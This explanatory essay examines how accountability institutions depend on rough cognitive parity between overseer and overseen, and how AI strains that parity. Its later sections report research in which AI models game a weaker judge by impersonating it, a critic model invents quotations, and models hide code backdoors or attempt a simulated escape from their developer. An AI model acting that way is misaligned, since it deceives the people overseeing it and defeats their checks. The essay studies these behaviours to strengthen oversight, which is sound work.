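# Accountability institutions and their reliance on rough cognitive parity between overseer and overseen

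## What accountability institutions do and what rough parity means

Accountability institutions make one party answer to another for what it has done. Examples include company audits, law courts, investigative journalism, regulatory inspection and elections. In each, an *overseer* (an auditor, judge, reporter, inspector or electorate) judges the conduct of an *overseen* party, usually a company, official or government, which knows far more about its own affairs than the overseer does.

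The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens traces the idea to 1085, when William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they possessed. Rulers now account to the ruled instead. An early step in that reversal was Magna Carta, which Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, reads as a complete accountability scheme: twenty-five barons kept watch on the king, any four of them could bring him a grievance and demand redress, and the barons could back the demand with armed force. The barons could tell that the king had wronged someone without needing any skill that his officials had and they lacked. Modern overseers judge bank balance sheets, drug trials and software, so they depend much more on being able to follow, with reasonable effort, what the overseen party tells them. Artificial intelligence puts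 that ability in question because one side can now buy far more or far better analysis than the other.

### Information, debate and judgment

Bovens defines accountability narrowly because the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In his definition, it is a relationship between an actor (the overseen party) and a forum (the overseer). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In practice, the process consists of information, debate and judgment.

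The treasurer of a tennis club, for example, has to provide information by giving the members the accounts once a year. The debate takes place at the annual meeting, where somebody asks why resurfacing the courts cost twice the quoted price and she has to answer. The judgment comes when the members approve or reject the accounts, and perhaps elect a different treasurer.

If the treasurer only pinned the accounts to a noticeboard, the club would have transparency but not what Bovens calls accountability, because nobody in particular would have the job of scrutinising them. He also wouldn't call it accountability if the members could question her but never act on her answers. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow, and they need not come from the overseer itself. Many national audit offices, for example, expose waste and then leave it to parliament to put pressure on the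 minister. In most years nothing happens to the treasurer, but she keeps her receipts because she expects to be questioned, and much of the value of accountability lies in this anticipation.

Debate requires more understanding from an overseer than obtaining information or imposing consequences does. A law can compel a treasurer to hand over the accounts, and voting to remove her takes power more than insight. But an overseer has to understand the treasurer's first answer to ask a useful follow-up question.

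All five institutions fit within Bovens's list of forums, but they differ considerably in the information they work from and how they can act on it.

In an audit, an outside accountant uses a company's books, samples of its records and confirmations from banks and customers to judge whether its managers have drawn up honest accounts. The sanction is an unfavourable opinion, which is damaging because investors and lenders read it.

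A court judges a defendant, or one party's claim against another, on evidence and argument that the parties mostly supply. It can award compensation, forbid conduct, fine and imprison. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed written standards.

Investigative reporters judge officials and companies from documents, public records and insiders' accounts. They can punish only with publicity, which can end careers and sometimes prompts prosecutors or voters to act.

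A regulatory inspector visits a factory, bank or care home, takes measurements and reads the records it must keep by law, to judge whether it follows the rules. Violations can lead to orders to fix the problem, fines or the loss of a licence.

Voters judge a government by their own experience of it and by what the press, the opposition and the government itself tell them. Their only sanction is to vote it out, and that one decision has to cover everything it did in office.

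### Having the file and understanding it

Oversight of a tennis club's treasurer can fail because she withholds the bank statements. The members then lack information, and the familiar remedy is to make her produce the statements. Oversight can also fail after she has disclosed everything. If the club's reserves are in an investment whose terms run to three hundred pages, and nobody at the meeting can tell whether it is sound, the members have the information but lack *analytic capacity*. This is the combined ability of people, tools and computing power to find, understand and evaluate evidence.

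More disclosure does little to fix a shortage of capacity, and may make it worse by adding pages to read. Heldt and Herzog (2021), in *The Limits of Transparency*, argue that open data is often far from sufficient for accountability, since outsiders cannot interpret the material or put it in context. They add that people learn to read an institution's data largely by being close to it, and so lose the distance they need to judge it fairly.

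Often an overseer lacks both things at once. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and its maker has kept its workings secret. That is a gap in information, and journalists at ProPublica partly got round it by comparing the program's predictions with what defendants went on to do. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, who applies Bovens's scheme to algorithms, doubts that publication would have been enough. A judge with a risk score in hand is unlikely to be able to assess the assumptions and data behind it, or how the many variables in such a model interact. COMPAS draws on 137 of them. (Busuioc also cites work in which models with two or three variables predicted as well, so the complexity that defeated outsiders may have bought very little.)

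The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's securities markets, received strong evidence of Bernard Madoff's fraud but failed to understand it. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money, until he confessed in December 2008. Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992. The 2005 version of one, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", set out about thirty red flags, including returns too consistent to be possible. The relatively inexperienced staff who handled it did not appreciate the analysis and focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser.

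In Kotz's account, the SEC could have caught Madoff by asking an independent third party whether his trades had taken place. Nothing in it suggests that the SEC had to match his knowledge of the markets. Examiners drafted a letter requesting such data but never sent it, on the grounds that the reply would take too long to review. In a later inquiry, investigators asked whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, learned that he held none, and did not follow up. Private firms with no power to compel disclosure saw the same warning signs and concluded that investing with him was unwise. The SEC did lack capacity, but a simple check would have made up for it, and some of the failure was due to staff not following through. The SEC's examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them to hesitant investors as a reason to trust him.

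An overseer has *rough cognitive parity* with the party it oversees when it can follow and test that party's account with the effort it can spare. The two need not be equally clever or spend equal amounts. A small inspectorate can have rough parity with a large company whose claims are easy to test. If testing the claims would take every analyst the overseer employs, even a large regulator can lack it.

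### Cognitive comparability

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that political theorists rely on "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between governors and governed. They rarely mention this condition and never had to, because it had always held. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when its justification rests on reasons accessible to all citizens, so citizens must be able to follow those reasons. Philip Pettit ties freedom to the power to contest those who rule, which is of little use to people who cannot tell when an interference is arbitrary. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its thinking, but they must be able to judge its track record.

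Rost then separates two ways in which reasoning can be out of reach. *Opacity* means that people cannot get at the reasoning, either because somebody is hiding it or because they lack the tools to read it. *Incomprehensibility* means that people could not follow the reasoning even with full access, because its steps exceed what a human mind can do. A judge's two-hundred-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent enough reader can follow it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Rost regards opacity as an engineering problem that may yield to better methods of interpreting AI systems, and is pessimistic only about incomprehensibility. He admits that the line between them is open to dispute, and that his verdict on legitimacy would soften considerably if what looks incomprehensible turned out to be merely opaque. Opacity can persist even when it is curable. COMPAS is a simple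 statistical model that people could understand, but when the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on its use in 2016, it could not compel disclosure and instead required warnings to judges.

Rost applies tests from democratic theory to an entity that he has defined as beyond human understanding, so its failure may seem built in. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for six existing institutions, and that a rigged framework would have failed them all. This shows that the tests can tell one human institution from another. It does less to answer the objection about the case Rost cares most about, where the result still depends largely on his definition.

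That case concerns a superintelligent AI system with binding authority over some domain, such as compliance with treaties. Auditors, courts and inspectors mainly face people and organisations whose AI is stronger than their own. A company with superb AI still has directors, whom a court can question under oath and a regulator can ban, whereas Rost notes that dismissing personnel has no counterpart when the governing agent is not a person. An inspectorate may also be able to obtain AI as good as the company's, while no citizen can obtain a new cognitive architecture. Most of the gaps that matter for the five institutions are therefore gaps in what an overseer has the resources to follow and test.

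Managers who act on the output of a system they do not understand cannot explain their own conduct to an auditor. Busuioc observes that the features a deep learning system relies on may mean nothing even to its designers. In that case, the debate that Bovens's definition requires cannot take place even if the company is entirely candid.

### The objection from expertise

An obvious objection to much of this is that overseers have never matched the people they oversee. Juries without medical training decide malpractice suits, and ministers who know little chemistry run departments full of chemists.

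The economist Robin Hanson made a general version of the argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that disputes the fear that people will lose out catastrophically to capable AI systems acting on their behalf. Economists have written extensively about principals, who hire others to act for them, and agents, the people they hire. They have identified many things that make agents troublesome, such as hidden actions, noisy results and a shortage of comparable agents, but according to Hanson they have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, all else equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch looking for people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child does worse by hiring abler ones.

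*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, by Carlier and Davidson, reports finding two papers that model a principal who reasons less well than the agent, after an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists. When economists limit anyone's rationality, they tend to limit both sides alike or make the principal the abler party. This considerably weakens Hanson's evidence, because a literature that assumes parity cannot show what happens without it. Hanson replied that one can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that the burden of argument lies on whoever expects AI to be radically different. That is fair as far as it goes, but his claim depends heavily on "all else equal". Stronger AI may well make actions easier to hide and tasks harder to monitor, and Carlier and Davidson expect agents to take more for themselves under those conditions.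 As for the monarch, child rulers have usually had regents, adults who could follow what the ministers were doing.

Central banks are a better test of the objection because they are a working example. Legislatures delegate interest rates to central banks because elected politicians are always tempted by a short inflationary boom. Few legislators could reconstruct a central bank's forecast, but the bank publishes minutes, its head has to testify, and politicians choose the successor. Rost discusses this case and replies that the gap in expertise is *bounded*. Legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, assess the bank's reasons, and replace its leadership. They know less than the central bankers, but enough to form their own judgment. Under what Rost calls a *radical* gap, they would lose that independent judgment and the checks that depend on it.

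It is unclear how well legislators manage even the bounded gap. Schonhardt-Bailey, Dann and Chapman (2022), in *The accountability gap*, compared monetary policy hearings in Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2009, as both countries entered the same financial crisis. They used quantitative text analysis of the transcripts to check whether legislators and central bankers were discussing the same themes, then coded selected exchanges by hand. Members of the House of Commons Treasury Committee held a real dialogue with the Bank of England on all the substantive themes, with almost no partisan rhetoric. Members of Congress had little reciprocal dialogue with the chair of the Federal Reserve and tended to drift from monetary policy to matters that would please their constituents. Schonhardt-Bailey's *Congress has a very limited ability to hold central bankers to account* finds that Congress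 has been largely unable to seriously challenge the Federal Reserve since the 1970s. She blames a lack of expertise in monetary policy, but also electoral incentives, the extreme transparency of the hearings and the size of the committees.

Both legislatures were questioning highly expert central banks, and one did much better than the other, so the gap in expertise cannot explain everything. Shared themes show that the two sides were talking about the same thing, which an overseer needs, but not that the British members would have caught a mistake. Heldt and Herzog are more worried about the European Central Bank, because so many of the economists competent to criticise it belong to the professional community that has formed around it. They argue that outsiders need "competent antagonism", criticism from people who understand the subject and have no stake in agreeing, and they propose an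 independent advisory board to supply it.

Central banks are also easier to oversee because one large part of their conduct can be tested with little expertise. The government sets the Bank of England a numerical inflation target, and anybody can compare the published inflation rate with it. When the bank misses the target and blames an oil shock, that comparison is no longer enough, and the committee has to judge the explanation. To do that, it needs analytic capacity, either its own or borrowed.

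The example partly supports Rost's reply, because it shows that oversight can survive a considerable gap when the overseer has competent help and something simple to measure. It does not show how wide a gap is too wide, and Rost sets no sharp threshold. He calls a gap radical when it degrades mechanisms that work under the gaps found in existing institutions. On that definition, a legislature finds out that the gap is too wide only after its hearings have stopped working.

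## How to test whether an institution depends on parity

Six questions, asked in order, can give the early warning that Rost's definition of a radical gap does not:

1. Who must match whom: the overseer and the overseen, or two rival parties?
2. Does the overseer judge reasoning or observable fact?
3. Is checking cheaper than producing?
4. Does the institution treat the cost of producing a document as a sign of real work?
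5. Can the overseer choose what to examine?
6. Do outcomes become visible later?

It helps to test an institution one task at a time. An inspector who measures the smoke from a factory's chimney and then reads the factory's explanation for it is doing two tasks, and may need parity only for the second.

### Working through the questions

Some overseers investigate for themselves, so they need analytic capacity comparable to that of the party they oversee. Others, such as civil judges, leave most of the investigating to two rivals and choose between their accounts. These overseers can be much weaker than either rival as long as the rivals are roughly equal, because each rival has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. When a tax authority takes a company to court, the important gap is between the authority and the company, and giving the judge better AI would not close it.

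Some oversight tasks do not require the overseer to follow an argument. If the overseer can establish the relevant fact without help from the overseen party, the task depends very little on parity. A police officer with a speed gun does not need to understand engines, and the reading is the same even if the driver is a brilliant engineer. Regulators could likewise check whether Madoff's trades had taken place without relying on him.

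Where the overseer does have to judge reasoning, its need for parity depends largely on how hard the reasoning is to check. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute. The solution is *checkable evidence*, meaning evidence that a weaker party can verify without being able to produce it. By contrast, the only way to test a bank's valuation of an unusual loan may be to value the loan again with data and models about as good as the bank's, in which case the overseer needs full parity.

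Institutions often rely on documents taking effort to produce, without having decided to. A two-hundred-page application with consistent tables and a full bibliography used to take months, so an official who only skimmed it still learned that the applicant had probably done the work. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same assumption in scientific publishing, where a fabricated study can now have the method, data, citations and vocabulary of a real one. Effort worked as a signal while faking a document took more work than the fake was worth. Once a document takes almost no effort to produce, an official can learn nothing from its length and polish. These aren't evidence of fraud either, since honest applicants use the same AI tools. A quick way to find this dependence is to ask what the institution would do if every submission looked immaculate.

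An overseer that chooses unpredictably what to examine forces the other side to keep everything in order. If the overseen party makes the selection instead, the overseer will see only the best of it. Even random selection can miss rare errors. Suppose a company holds 5,000 records and an auditor checks 100 of them at random. If 50 are false, the auditor has about a 64% chance of drawing at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 2%, and that one may be the one that matters. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg note that auditing a small sample of the work done by rented computers assumes that wrong outputs, if there are any, are relatively frequent.

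Finally, an overseer who cannot follow the reasoning may still judge by results, as anyone can check whether a central bank has met its inflation target. Results help only if it is clear whose conduct produced them and if they arrive while someone can still act on them. A pension fund, for example, can look healthy for decades while relying on a bad assumption.

One good answer can outweigh several bad ones, so the answers do not add up to a score. An overseer who understands none of the argument may still do well if the results come out within a year and nobody can fake them. In AI, the tasks most exposed to a gap between overseer and overseen are those where the overseer must follow reasoning that takes as much work to check as to produce, and where nothing later shows whether it was right.

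### Three routes to failure

*Detection failure* means that the overseer examines the matter and misses the violation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing the work of AI agents. They tested the work and looked over the results, but they did not run the check that would have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied substantially from task to task while their confidence stayed flat, so they could not use their confidence to tell when they were missing defects. An overseen party that hides its violations on purpose will presumably be harder to catch.

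*Overload* means that material arrives faster than the overseer can examine it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and links it to reviewers who trust automated systems too much and rubber-stamp repeated approvals. Overload arises because, as Stanford Law School points out, another AI-generated output may cost very little, while each disputed case still needs somebody's attention. It is easy to miss in the records because reviewers can keep signing. The health insurer Cigna reportedly let its physicians deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

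*One-sided advocacy* means that a decision-maker hears a much better case from one side because that side has greater analytic capacity. This can happen even when all the evidence is genuine and the decision-maker has ample time to read it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) includes an extreme version, in which AI models judged claims about Covid-19 and climate change after hearing from a single adviser. A correct adviser made the judge more accurate, but a confidently wrong one made the judge much less accurate. Hearing two opposed debaters protected the judge better, though the order of speakers and the strength of the debaters still made a difference for one of the models.

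Oversight can also fail when an institution has the capacity for it but does not use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because the organisation may forgo oversight out of negligence or to save money. The SEC's failure to follow up its own questions to Madoff was partly a failure to use the capacity it had.

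### When examination deters

Detection failure and overload look alike from outside because both leave violations unpunished. A simple model of deterrence distinguishes them. A hypothetical agency that pays research subsidies receives 4,000 claims a year from companies and has the staff to examine 1,000, which it picks at random. Its *examination rate*, a, is therefore 0.25. Its *detection rate*, d, is the chance that an examination finds a violation if there is one, here 0.4. A false claim brings a company a gain, g, of 1 million, which it keeps even if the agency catches it. If caught, it also pays a penalty, F, of 20 million.

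A company that files honestly gains nothing from fraud and risks nothing. One that files a false claim gets g for certain and loses F with probability a × d, because the agency must both pick the claim and see what is wrong with it. The expected profit from cheating is g − (a × d × F), so cheating does not pay when

a × d × F ≥ g

With the figures above, the expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.4 × 20 million, or 2 million. That is twice the gain, so a company that calculates this will file honestly.

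Now suppose that the companies get much better AI and the agency does not. If false claims become harder to detect, so that d falls to 0.15, the expected penalty drops to 0.75 million and cheating becomes profitable. Alternatively, false claims may be no more convincing than before, but claims of every kind become so easy to write that the agency receives 10,000. It can still examine only 1,000, so a falls to 0.1 and the expected penalty to 0.8 million. Deterrence fails again, even though the examiners are as good as they were. If both changes happen, the expected penalty is 0.3 million.

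Since the gain is a twentieth of the penalty, a × d has to stay at or above 0.05. Detection could therefore fall to 0.2 if the examination rate stayed at its original level, or the agency could handle up to 8,000 claims if the detection rate did. Crossing either threshold would have no visible effect, because the false claims the agency misses look like honest ones.

Stanford Law School offers the term "accountability elasticity" for the second kind of trouble. It means how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as its activity grows. In the example, claims rise by 150% and the capacity to examine them does not rise, so the elasticity is zero.

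The agency could raise the penalty. A fine of about 27 million would offset the fall in detection alone, and 25 million would offset the extra claims alone, but offsetting both would take about 67 million, which many companies could not pay. The agency could instead check all 10,000 claims, spending a tenth of the usual time on each. Then a rises to 1, and deterrence returns if the quick check finds at least 5% of the violations. This is risky because AI-written documents are especially good at looking right at a glance.

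The model assumes that companies know a and d and care only about the average result, but real managers may misjudge their chances or fear a scandal. It also gives every claim the same chance of examination. An agency that can pick out suspicious claims will do better, until companies learn what it finds suspicious. Finally, the model doesn't count the honest companies that an agency wrongly accuses, and there may be more of these if the agency tries to raise d by being more suspicious.

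It also treats the penalty as certain once the agency has found a violation. In practice the company can appeal, and one-sided advocacy then affects the expected penalty. If the company's lawyers overturn six findings in ten, the expected penalty falls from 2 million to 0.8 million, even though the agency examines as many claims as before and is just as good at spotting false ones.

Some omissions make the overseer's position look worse than it is. An *insider*, a person within the company who can report or refuse wrongdoing, may expose the fraud, or it may come to light when the research never appears. Many people are honest whether or not cheating pays. If the agency could also take back the gain, the condition would ease to a × d × (F + g) ≥ g. Both single failures would remain even then, because the two expected losses would be about 0.79 million and 0.84 million, still less than the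 gain.

### How a weak checker can catch a stronger party

The detection rate does not always collapse when the overseen party is more capable. Suppose a colour-blind woman wants to know whether two balls differ in colour, and she can ask only a man who sees colours but may be lying. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the balls differ in colour, but he can only guess if they are identical, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row would therefore give her good evidence that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

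In what computer scientists call an *interactive proof*, a limited verifier questions a powerful prover whom she does not trust. An honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but no prover, however powerful, can convince her of a false one except with very small probability.

The method extends to computations far too long for the verifier to repeat. *Delegating computation*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, describes proofs in which a server runs a computation for a client, and the client checks the result in time nearly proportional to the size of the input. In the general approach that Walfish and Blumberg explain, the prover records every step and encodes the record in a longer form. The verifier can then detect an invalid record by inspecting a few randomly chosen places in the encoding, whereas ordinary sampling would usually miss a single false entry. In one version, the verifier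 asks questions in rounds, and each answer restricts what the prover can consistently say next. Walfish and Blumberg compare this to a lawyer questioning a lying witness until he contradicts himself.

All this requires conditions that few institutions meet. The verifier has to know the program, the input (or at least a digital fingerprint of it) and the claimed output. The prover must not be able to predict the questions, or it can prepare answers that fool the verifier. An auditor could in principle use such a proof to confirm that a bank had calculated a ratio correctly from its ledger, however large the ledger was. The proof would not show that the loans in the ledger exist, so machine-checked proofs can be only a partial remedy.

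### Debate before a weak judge

Few of the claims that overseers judge take the form of a computation. For questions that people can settle only by argument, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting two AI systems against each other. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to find the flaws in the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

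One of their examples can be worked through with numbers. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures is false, and Bob, who can also count primes, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge can therefore catch a false total by doing some addition and one small test.

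In complexity theory, a judge with limited time can verify answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If both sides play perfectly, debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which a program tried to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two competing agents chose them.

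The prime-counting debate works because Bob is as good at counting as Alice and wants her to lose. It also needs a last step that the judge gets right and evidence that the judge can inspect. In Irving and colleagues' example, debating a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debate therefore still depends on parity, but between the two debaters rather than between the judge and the debaters.

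Theorists have since relaxed that requirement somewhat. The original framework assumed that an honest debater could do exponential work, meaning work that multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a far smaller, polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest side does exponentially more. In principle, this greatly helps an overseer with less computing power than its opponent, but the result applies to formally defined computations, not to arguments in ordinary language.

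*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows that an overseer can check far fewer cases when two provers compete. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two AI models predicts protein interactions more accurately, but checking each case takes an expensive experiment. She asks two powerful provers, only one of which is honest, to supply the results. If they disagree, she picks one disputed case, runs that experiment herself, and then trusts whichever prover was right. That one experiment lets her identify a model almost as good as the better one, whereas with a single prover she would have to check nearly every case to reach the same precision.

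The provers may have to do enormous amounts of work, and the proof assumes that at least one of them is honest. Canetti and colleagues think it is often enough for the provers to have opposed interests. Two advisers working for the same company would not assure her that either one is honest or that their interests are opposed.

### Experiments with a widening gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They expressed the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost. The researchers had AI models of various strengths play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They worked out how skill in each role rose with general ability,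 then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

The guard succeeded 13.5% of the time at Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, 10.0% when looking for a backdoor hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer. These figures assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which then vets the next. In debate, the judge was right 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin, so the judge gained almost nothing from the debate at that gap in ability. Success in the other games fell further as the gap grew.

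The slopes behind these estimates are more encouraging for debate. On one set of questions, abler judges did better while abler debaters won no more often. With backdoors, stronger attackers gained more than stronger guards did, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked rather than because they hid them better. The attackers were also models that had only been told to deceive, so the results may not apply to a party practiced at deception.

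Practice against an overseer makes a large difference. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, unchanging judge model accepted its answer. The model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and the judge's assessments gradually shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The researchers then added a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. When they switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, it became easier to fool again. Adding a round in which the first model replied to the critic restored some of the judge's reliability.

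The critic also needed constraints. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate through length alone, and it routinely invented quotations when arguing before the handicapped judge. The first half of this experiment should concern any institution that screens submissions with a fixed AI tool, because anyone who can obtain the tool can practise on it.

Adding a critic does not always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. The critic made the judge considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic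 had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. One judge checked answers for itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But anyone planning to rely on a critic can find out in advance whether the critic is better informed than the overseer, and whether the overseer's staff will check its claims. In these tests, a single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added almost nothing.

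A contest may be the wrong format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and the judge reviews the outcome. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. Cooperation would also make it easier for advisers to mislead the judge if they shared an interest in doing so.

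Debate seems to help people more than it helps weak AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics outside their expertise. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so debate took people from below chance to moderately above it. Weighted voting among several participants reached 65.3%. Accuracy was about 50% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An overseer that hands the judging to a cheap model could therefore get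 less accurate judgments with debate than without it.

Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues all used the same model on both sides of each debate. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when one advocate is much stronger. Experiments with unequal legal advocates address that situation more directly.

Presentation can change a verdict even between equals. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side padded its argument, used jargon, committed fallacies or exploited first impressions, while the facts of the story stayed the same. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using these styles, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to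 show which of the four styles was responsible. It probably also overstates the effect of an average attempt, because the researchers first tried the debates on six AI models and kept only those that swayed at least one. A company with far more AI than its opponent could similarly test thousands of versions of an argument on simulated judges before sending the best one to a real judge.

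## How to measure the gap in access to AI

In the experiments with weak judges, the researchers chose both models and knew how strong each one was. A real institution has to find this out. Its *access gap* is the difference between the AI it can use and the AI the other party can use, which depends on much more than which model each has bought. Two parties that subscribe to the same model can still have a large access gap if one can run it ten thousand times on records the other has never seen.

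### What to compare

Measuring the gap means comparing the overseer and the overseen on six things: the quality of their models, their computing budget, the date they got access, their data, their skilled staff and their legal permission to use the tools. The table makes this comparison for an invented supervisor that has to judge how a large bank values its loans.

| What to compare | Supervisor | Bank |
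|---|---|---|
| Model quality | A public model, one generation old | The best public model |
| Computing budget | $200,000 a year for all examinations | $5 million a year for loan valuation alone |
| Date of access | Four months after release, when procurement ends | The day of release |
| Data | Quarterly totals, plus whatever it requests | Every loan record, updated daily |
| Skilled staff | Three people who can run the tools and check the results | Sixty |
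| Legal permission | May not put customer data on an outside company's servers | May do so under its own contracts |

Replacing the supervisor's older model, its most obvious weakness, would help very little here, because no model can tell from quarterly totals whether a particular loan is overvalued. If the supervisor demanded the loan records, its own rules would stop it from feeding them to the model. If it changed those rules, it would have only three people to check the results. For each row, it helps to ask what the supervisor could do if only that difference disappeared.

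Computing budgets matter even when both sides use the same model, because the side with the larger budget can run it more times and keep the best result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a certain loophole on each attempt. Ten attempts give it a 40% chance and a hundred attempts more than 99%, provided the attempts are independent and somebody recognises the loophole.

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on computer security, divides the advantages of AI into speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Scale mainly threatens the examination rate, because it overloads the overseer. Sophistication, the ability to take more factors into account than a person could, mainly threatens the detection rate. Speed hurts an overseer that works to a deadline and receives 5,000 pages the night before. Scope, the range of tasks that one system can take on, lets a company plan its taxes, accounts and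 lobbying together, while a separate agency oversees each.

If the overseer can afford one, a trial on real work measures the gap better than any comparison of resources. A bank supervisor, for example, could take old cases in which the truth eventually came out and have a team use the best AI it can get to rewrite the documents and hide the problem. The share of problems that the supervisor's examiners then find estimates the detection rate. The estimate will probably be too high if the bank being supervised has better AI than the team.

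Sometimes the overseer has better access to AI than the party it oversees. A prosecutor's office might use AI to search ten years of a defendant's messages, while the defendant's lawyer has a few hours and an ordinary AI subscription. Advocacy may then become one-sided in the state's favour. An assessor therefore has to measure both parties' access before deciding who needs help.

### What financial supervisors report

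The closest thing to a large-scale comparison comes from finance. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. Both groups rated their own adoption of AI on a five-step scale: "very limited or not at all", "exploring", "piloting", "scaling" and "transforming". Among the firms, 40% chose one of the top two steps, compared with 20% of the authorities.

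When the survey came out in April, Reuters reported in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* that firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors. That is true only of the top two steps of adoption. If pilots are included, 81% of firms and 52% of supervisors had adopted AI. Among firms, 47% of financial technology companies had reached the top two steps, compared with 30% of traditional institutions.

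Results differed greatly by national income. In advanced economies, 51% of firms and 33% of authorities were on the top two steps, compared with 32% and 10% in emerging and developing economies. Firms were about one and a half times as likely as authorities to reach those steps in the richer countries, and about three times as likely in the poorer ones. Only two of the authorities were North American, so the survey provides almost no evidence about regulators in the United States.

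The centre also asked authorities what data they collect about AI in the industry. On "AI adoption levels & patterns", 24% of about 120 authorities already collected data, 34% planned to start within two years and 43% had no plan to (figures are rounded). Only 5% collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. These answers are arguably more worrying than the adoption figures, because a supervisor that collects no data on its banks' AI cannot fill in the bank's column of the table.

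Self-reported adoption is a weak measure of the access gap. Participation in the centre's survey was voluntary, and the centre warns that organisations more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond. It also suspects that respondents were often the people championing AI in their firms, who have reasons to describe the results favourably. More importantly, a firm can be "scaling" AI without becoming harder to oversee. Firms most commonly used AI internally, for tasks such as automating routine processes, and even an excellent customer-service chatbot does not help a bank defend a doubtful loan valuation.

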